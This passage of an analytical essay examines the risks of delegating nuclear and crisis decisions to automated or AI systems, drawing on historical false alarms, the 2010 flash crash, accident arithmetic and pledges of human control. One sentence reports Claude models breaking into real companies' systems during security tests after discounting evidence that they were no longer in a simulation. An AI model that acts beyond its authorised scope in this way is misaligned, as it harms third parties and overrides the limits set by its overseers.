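Nuclear-armed drones could produce both kinds of risk. Depp and Scharre point out that a government could send one on patrol as a signal in a crisis, before anyone had decided to use its weapon. In 2017 a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles, from Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost contact with it. B would have reason to fear a nuclear-armed drone that could go astray in this way, but the danger would last until the drone came home, even if B gave way on the first day. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater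 drone that could in principle go on such patrols.

### Two false alarms

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve more missiles, and ground radars had detected nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction. The alarm came at a bad time, since the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe and NATO was preparing an exercise, as Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) recount in *False alarm, nuclear danger*.

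It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as popular accounts say he did. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that Soviet forces did not treat a satellite warning as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first would land. Even if Petrov had wrongly reported an attack, the Soviets might therefore not have launched. An automatic system that acted on satellite data alone would have lacked this check. Developers could require such a system to wait for radar, and could add Petrov's rule that a handful of missiles is not an attack. But a rival that knew the rule could begin its attack with a handful.

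Human judgement worked less well in the United States three years earlier. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the events from declassified documents. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 of them 18 seconds later. Two minutes after the first reading, a duty officer sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD, the command that collected data from all the warning sensors, had detected nothing and said so.

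During one false alarm, a display showed that 220 missiles had already hit the United States. By 2:40 NORAD had judged the information false, but at 2:49 an officer at the Pentagon raised the alert conference to a higher level, and a flying command post for the Pacific took off. The episode lasted 33 minutes. A 47-cent computer chip had caused it by inserting the digit 2 into a message reporting the number of incoming missiles. The fault recurred three days later, and the Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again, although the system was by then known to be producing errors.

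Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees very little, because the operators followed their checklists even when direct data from satellites and radars contradicted the display. An AI assessment would be harder to dismiss than a random number. Operators could telephone NORAD about a strange figure, but calling about an AI assessment might not help if the people at the other end did not know how the AI had reached it.

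The same applies to Perimeter's sensors. RAND, a research organisation, treats a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three main ways an inadvertent nuclear conflict could begin. When an interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the system, he said it was off and would be activated only in a crisis.

### Machines that react to each other

In 1980 people had half an hour to sort out the confusion. Automated systems can cause damage much faster, as happened in the US stock market on 6 May 2010. According to a report by the two federal market regulators that September, a trading firm's program began selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period,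 high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. At its lowest point the Dow Jones index was down about 9 percent on the day.

The fall in futures prices stopped after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Prices recovered much of the loss within minutes, and the exchanges cancelled many of the trades made at the most absurd prices. Two states in a crisis have no exchange above them that can impose a pause, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Suppose each side's system raises its alert by one step whenever the other does, each response takes one second, and the tenth step, counting both sides together, is a launch. If a faulty sensor triggers the first step, the launch comes about nine seconds later, even though both systems followed their rules.

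A delegate can also be wrong about whether its surroundings are real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reported that Claude models broke into real companies' systems during four security tests after discounting evidence that they were no longer in the simulation their instructions described.

### When an accident cancels the gain

Suppose a delegate raises A's result from 30 to 50 in each crisis, and there is a chance p that it starts a war by accident and nobody stops it. If the accident leaves A 10,000 worse off than the settlement, A's average result is

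50 − 10,000p

This equals 30, the result without a delegate, when p is 20/10,000, or 0.2 percent. If the chance of an accident per crisis is higher than that, A is better off deciding for itself.

| Loss from an accident | Highest chance per crisis at which the delegate still pays | Accident-free tests needed to show this |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | about 150 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| 100,000 | 0.02% | about 15,000 |
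| 1,000,000 | 0.002% | about 150,000 |

The last column gives the number of simulated crises without an accident that A would need to be 95 percent confident that the chance was low enough, if the simulations were a fair sample of real crises. There have been too few real crises to settle the matter either. If a delegate had managed one side in all 512 international crises since 1918 without an accident, its true accident rate could still be almost 0.6 percent, three times the highest rate the example allows.

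The calculation also favors the delegate in other ways. The gain of 20 assumes that B can see the demand and that A's officials can't easily withdraw it, and the calculation leaves out the accident's effect on B and everyone else.

The longer the delegate stays switched on, the more reliably it must reject false warnings. Before June 1980, US warning computers produced false data two or three times a year, according to NORAD. At that rate, if A has one serious crisis every ten years and its delegate is always on, the delegate will face about 25 false warnings in that time. To keep the total chance of an accident below 0.2 percent, it must act on no more than one false warning in 12,500. If A switches the delegate on only for a crisis lasting a month, it will face one false warning in every five crises on average, and can act on about one in 100 within the same limit.

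This is a strong argument for Korobushin's practice of leaving the system off. But someone must then decide to switch it on during the crisis, and B may doubt that A's leaders will do it, just as it doubts their other threats. Tension also makes a false warning look more plausible, so the error rate would probably be higher in the month when the delegate was running.

### A proposal for an American dead hand

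In 2019 two US deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States build an automatic system of its own. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summarises their argument that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and AI have cut the time a president would have to respond to an attack. Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that it can't prevent retaliation, and they thought the United States was becoming less able to sustain that belief. They suggested an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack, decide on the response and direct the forces.

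They also listed alternatives. The United States could strengthen its ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, adopt a policy of striking first on warning, or station nuclear weapons near its rivals' borders to push them into arms talks.

The proposed American system would act on its own assessment of an incoming threat, before leaders could act, whereas Perimeter looked for nuclear explosions that had already happened and gave leaders a reason to wait. The American system would therefore depend on the kind of data that was wrong in 1980 and 1983.

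Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation, told Field that nobody has real data on nuclear attacks between countries to train such a system on, so developers would have to rely entirely on simulations. He also argued that a country able to retaliate after an attack can tolerate having less time to react. Lowther and McGiffin reply that a second strike means an enemy has already landed a first one. Their reply is persuasive if an automatic launch would reduce the damage, or if an enemy doubts that the United States could still respond. But safer communications and forces that can survive an attack would remove that doubt without the risk of launching on a false alarm. Depp and Scharre recommend this course and want the United States to rule out dead-hand systems explicitly.

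The proposal is also a weak example of strategic delegation, because it deals more with whether the United States could retaliate in time than with whether it would want to. An enemy that already believes a president would retaliate after a nuclear attack would learn little from a machine that would do the same.

### Pledges, laws and directives

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, Britain, France and China, have pledged some form of human control over nuclear weapons, though the wording varies. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain promised the same year that its weapons would remain under "human political control" at all times, and France joined the two countries in a statement on the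 need for human control.

China followed in November 2024, when President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, then the senior White House official for arms control, says that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting, but declines to call it an agreement. The sentence is shorter and narrower than the American pledge and has no means of checking compliance. Each military keeps its use of AI secret.

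The United States also gave up little by making its pledge. Chris McGuire, who suggested the idea while working at the White House in 2021, recalls in the same interview that defence officials found it odd, and that it got into the review almost because they had more pressing concerns. By Fearon's reasoning, a rival learns little from a promise that a state loses nothing by making or breaking, so a rival could not safely rely on this one in a war.

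The American defence authorisation act for 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. Members of both parties introduced a bill in April 2023 that would go further by banning funds for any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". Depp and Scharre favour legislation because a future administration could not drop it on its own. They cite a precedent from the 1980s, when Congress required a human decision "at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences.

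For other weapons, the main rule is a Defense Department directive issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define a minimum level or ban autonomous weapons. Senior officials must review certain systems before the department develops or fields them, but the department can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

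The United Nations General Assembly passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and another in late 2025 on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control. None is binding, and not every nuclear-armed state supported the last one.

### Roles that remain open

These limits mainly cover the decision to use a nuclear weapon first. They leave much unrestricted before and after that decision, and in conflicts without nuclear weapons.

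The most obvious way for AI to influence a crisis decision is by advising the people who make it. The US military already uses AI to process satellite images and drone video, and commanders in the war against Iran reportedly received information through Maven. McGuire expects AI throughout the American nuclear command system, including early warning, with only the decision to launch reserved for the president. Vaddi adds that it could recommend targets and track which ones earlier strikes had destroyed. Depp and Scharre ask whether the American pledge would allow an official to give the president an algorithm's recommendation to attack without assessing the evidence independently, a question the pledge does not settle.

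A disposition could enter through such advice without anyone choosing it. Depp and Scharre give the example of software that detects signs of a missile being fueled. If the software labels this "fueling", an analyst may look for more evidence. If it labels it "preparing to launch", the analyst may already be thinking about how to respond. A government could keep its promise of human control and still receive hawkish warnings because of a label a developer picked.

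The pledges are also vague about what happens after the first nuclear decision. Vaddi describes a president approving a general option, after which autonomous conventional weapons already in the region would find and strike individual targets. McGuire insists that a human must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons, but expects governments to delegate much more once a nuclear war is under way. A rival deciding whether to continue such a war might then face an AI delegate for the first time, with no chance to learn its disposition beforehand.

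None of the limits covers negotiation. A government could let an AI system receive offers, refuse those below 50 and draft replies without breaking any promise, as long as people kept control of the nuclear weapons. In a nuclear crisis, the system's refusal would not bind leaders, who could still settle. In a trade war or a dispute over fishing rights, however, a government could let the system impose tariffs or send out patrol boats after a refusal, which would make the threat real.

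Conventional weapons leave the most room for automatic response. McGuire thinks a complete ban on autonomous weapons is probably not militarily viable, and notes that Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons in its negotiations with the Defense Department only because the technology was not ready. A state could legally put an air-defence system or a swarm of drones under a delegate that fires when a rival crosses a published line. Accidents would usually be smaller than with a nuclear system, so by the arithmetic above, more errors would be tolerable.

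Human supervision has not prevented accidents with existing automatic response systems. American Patriot missile batteries under human supervision shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If a battery on a tense border mistakenly shot down a rival's aircraft, the rival would have to decide whether the shooting was a malfunction or deliberate policy. A government that had advertised its battery as hawkish would struggle to convince the rival that it was a malfunction.
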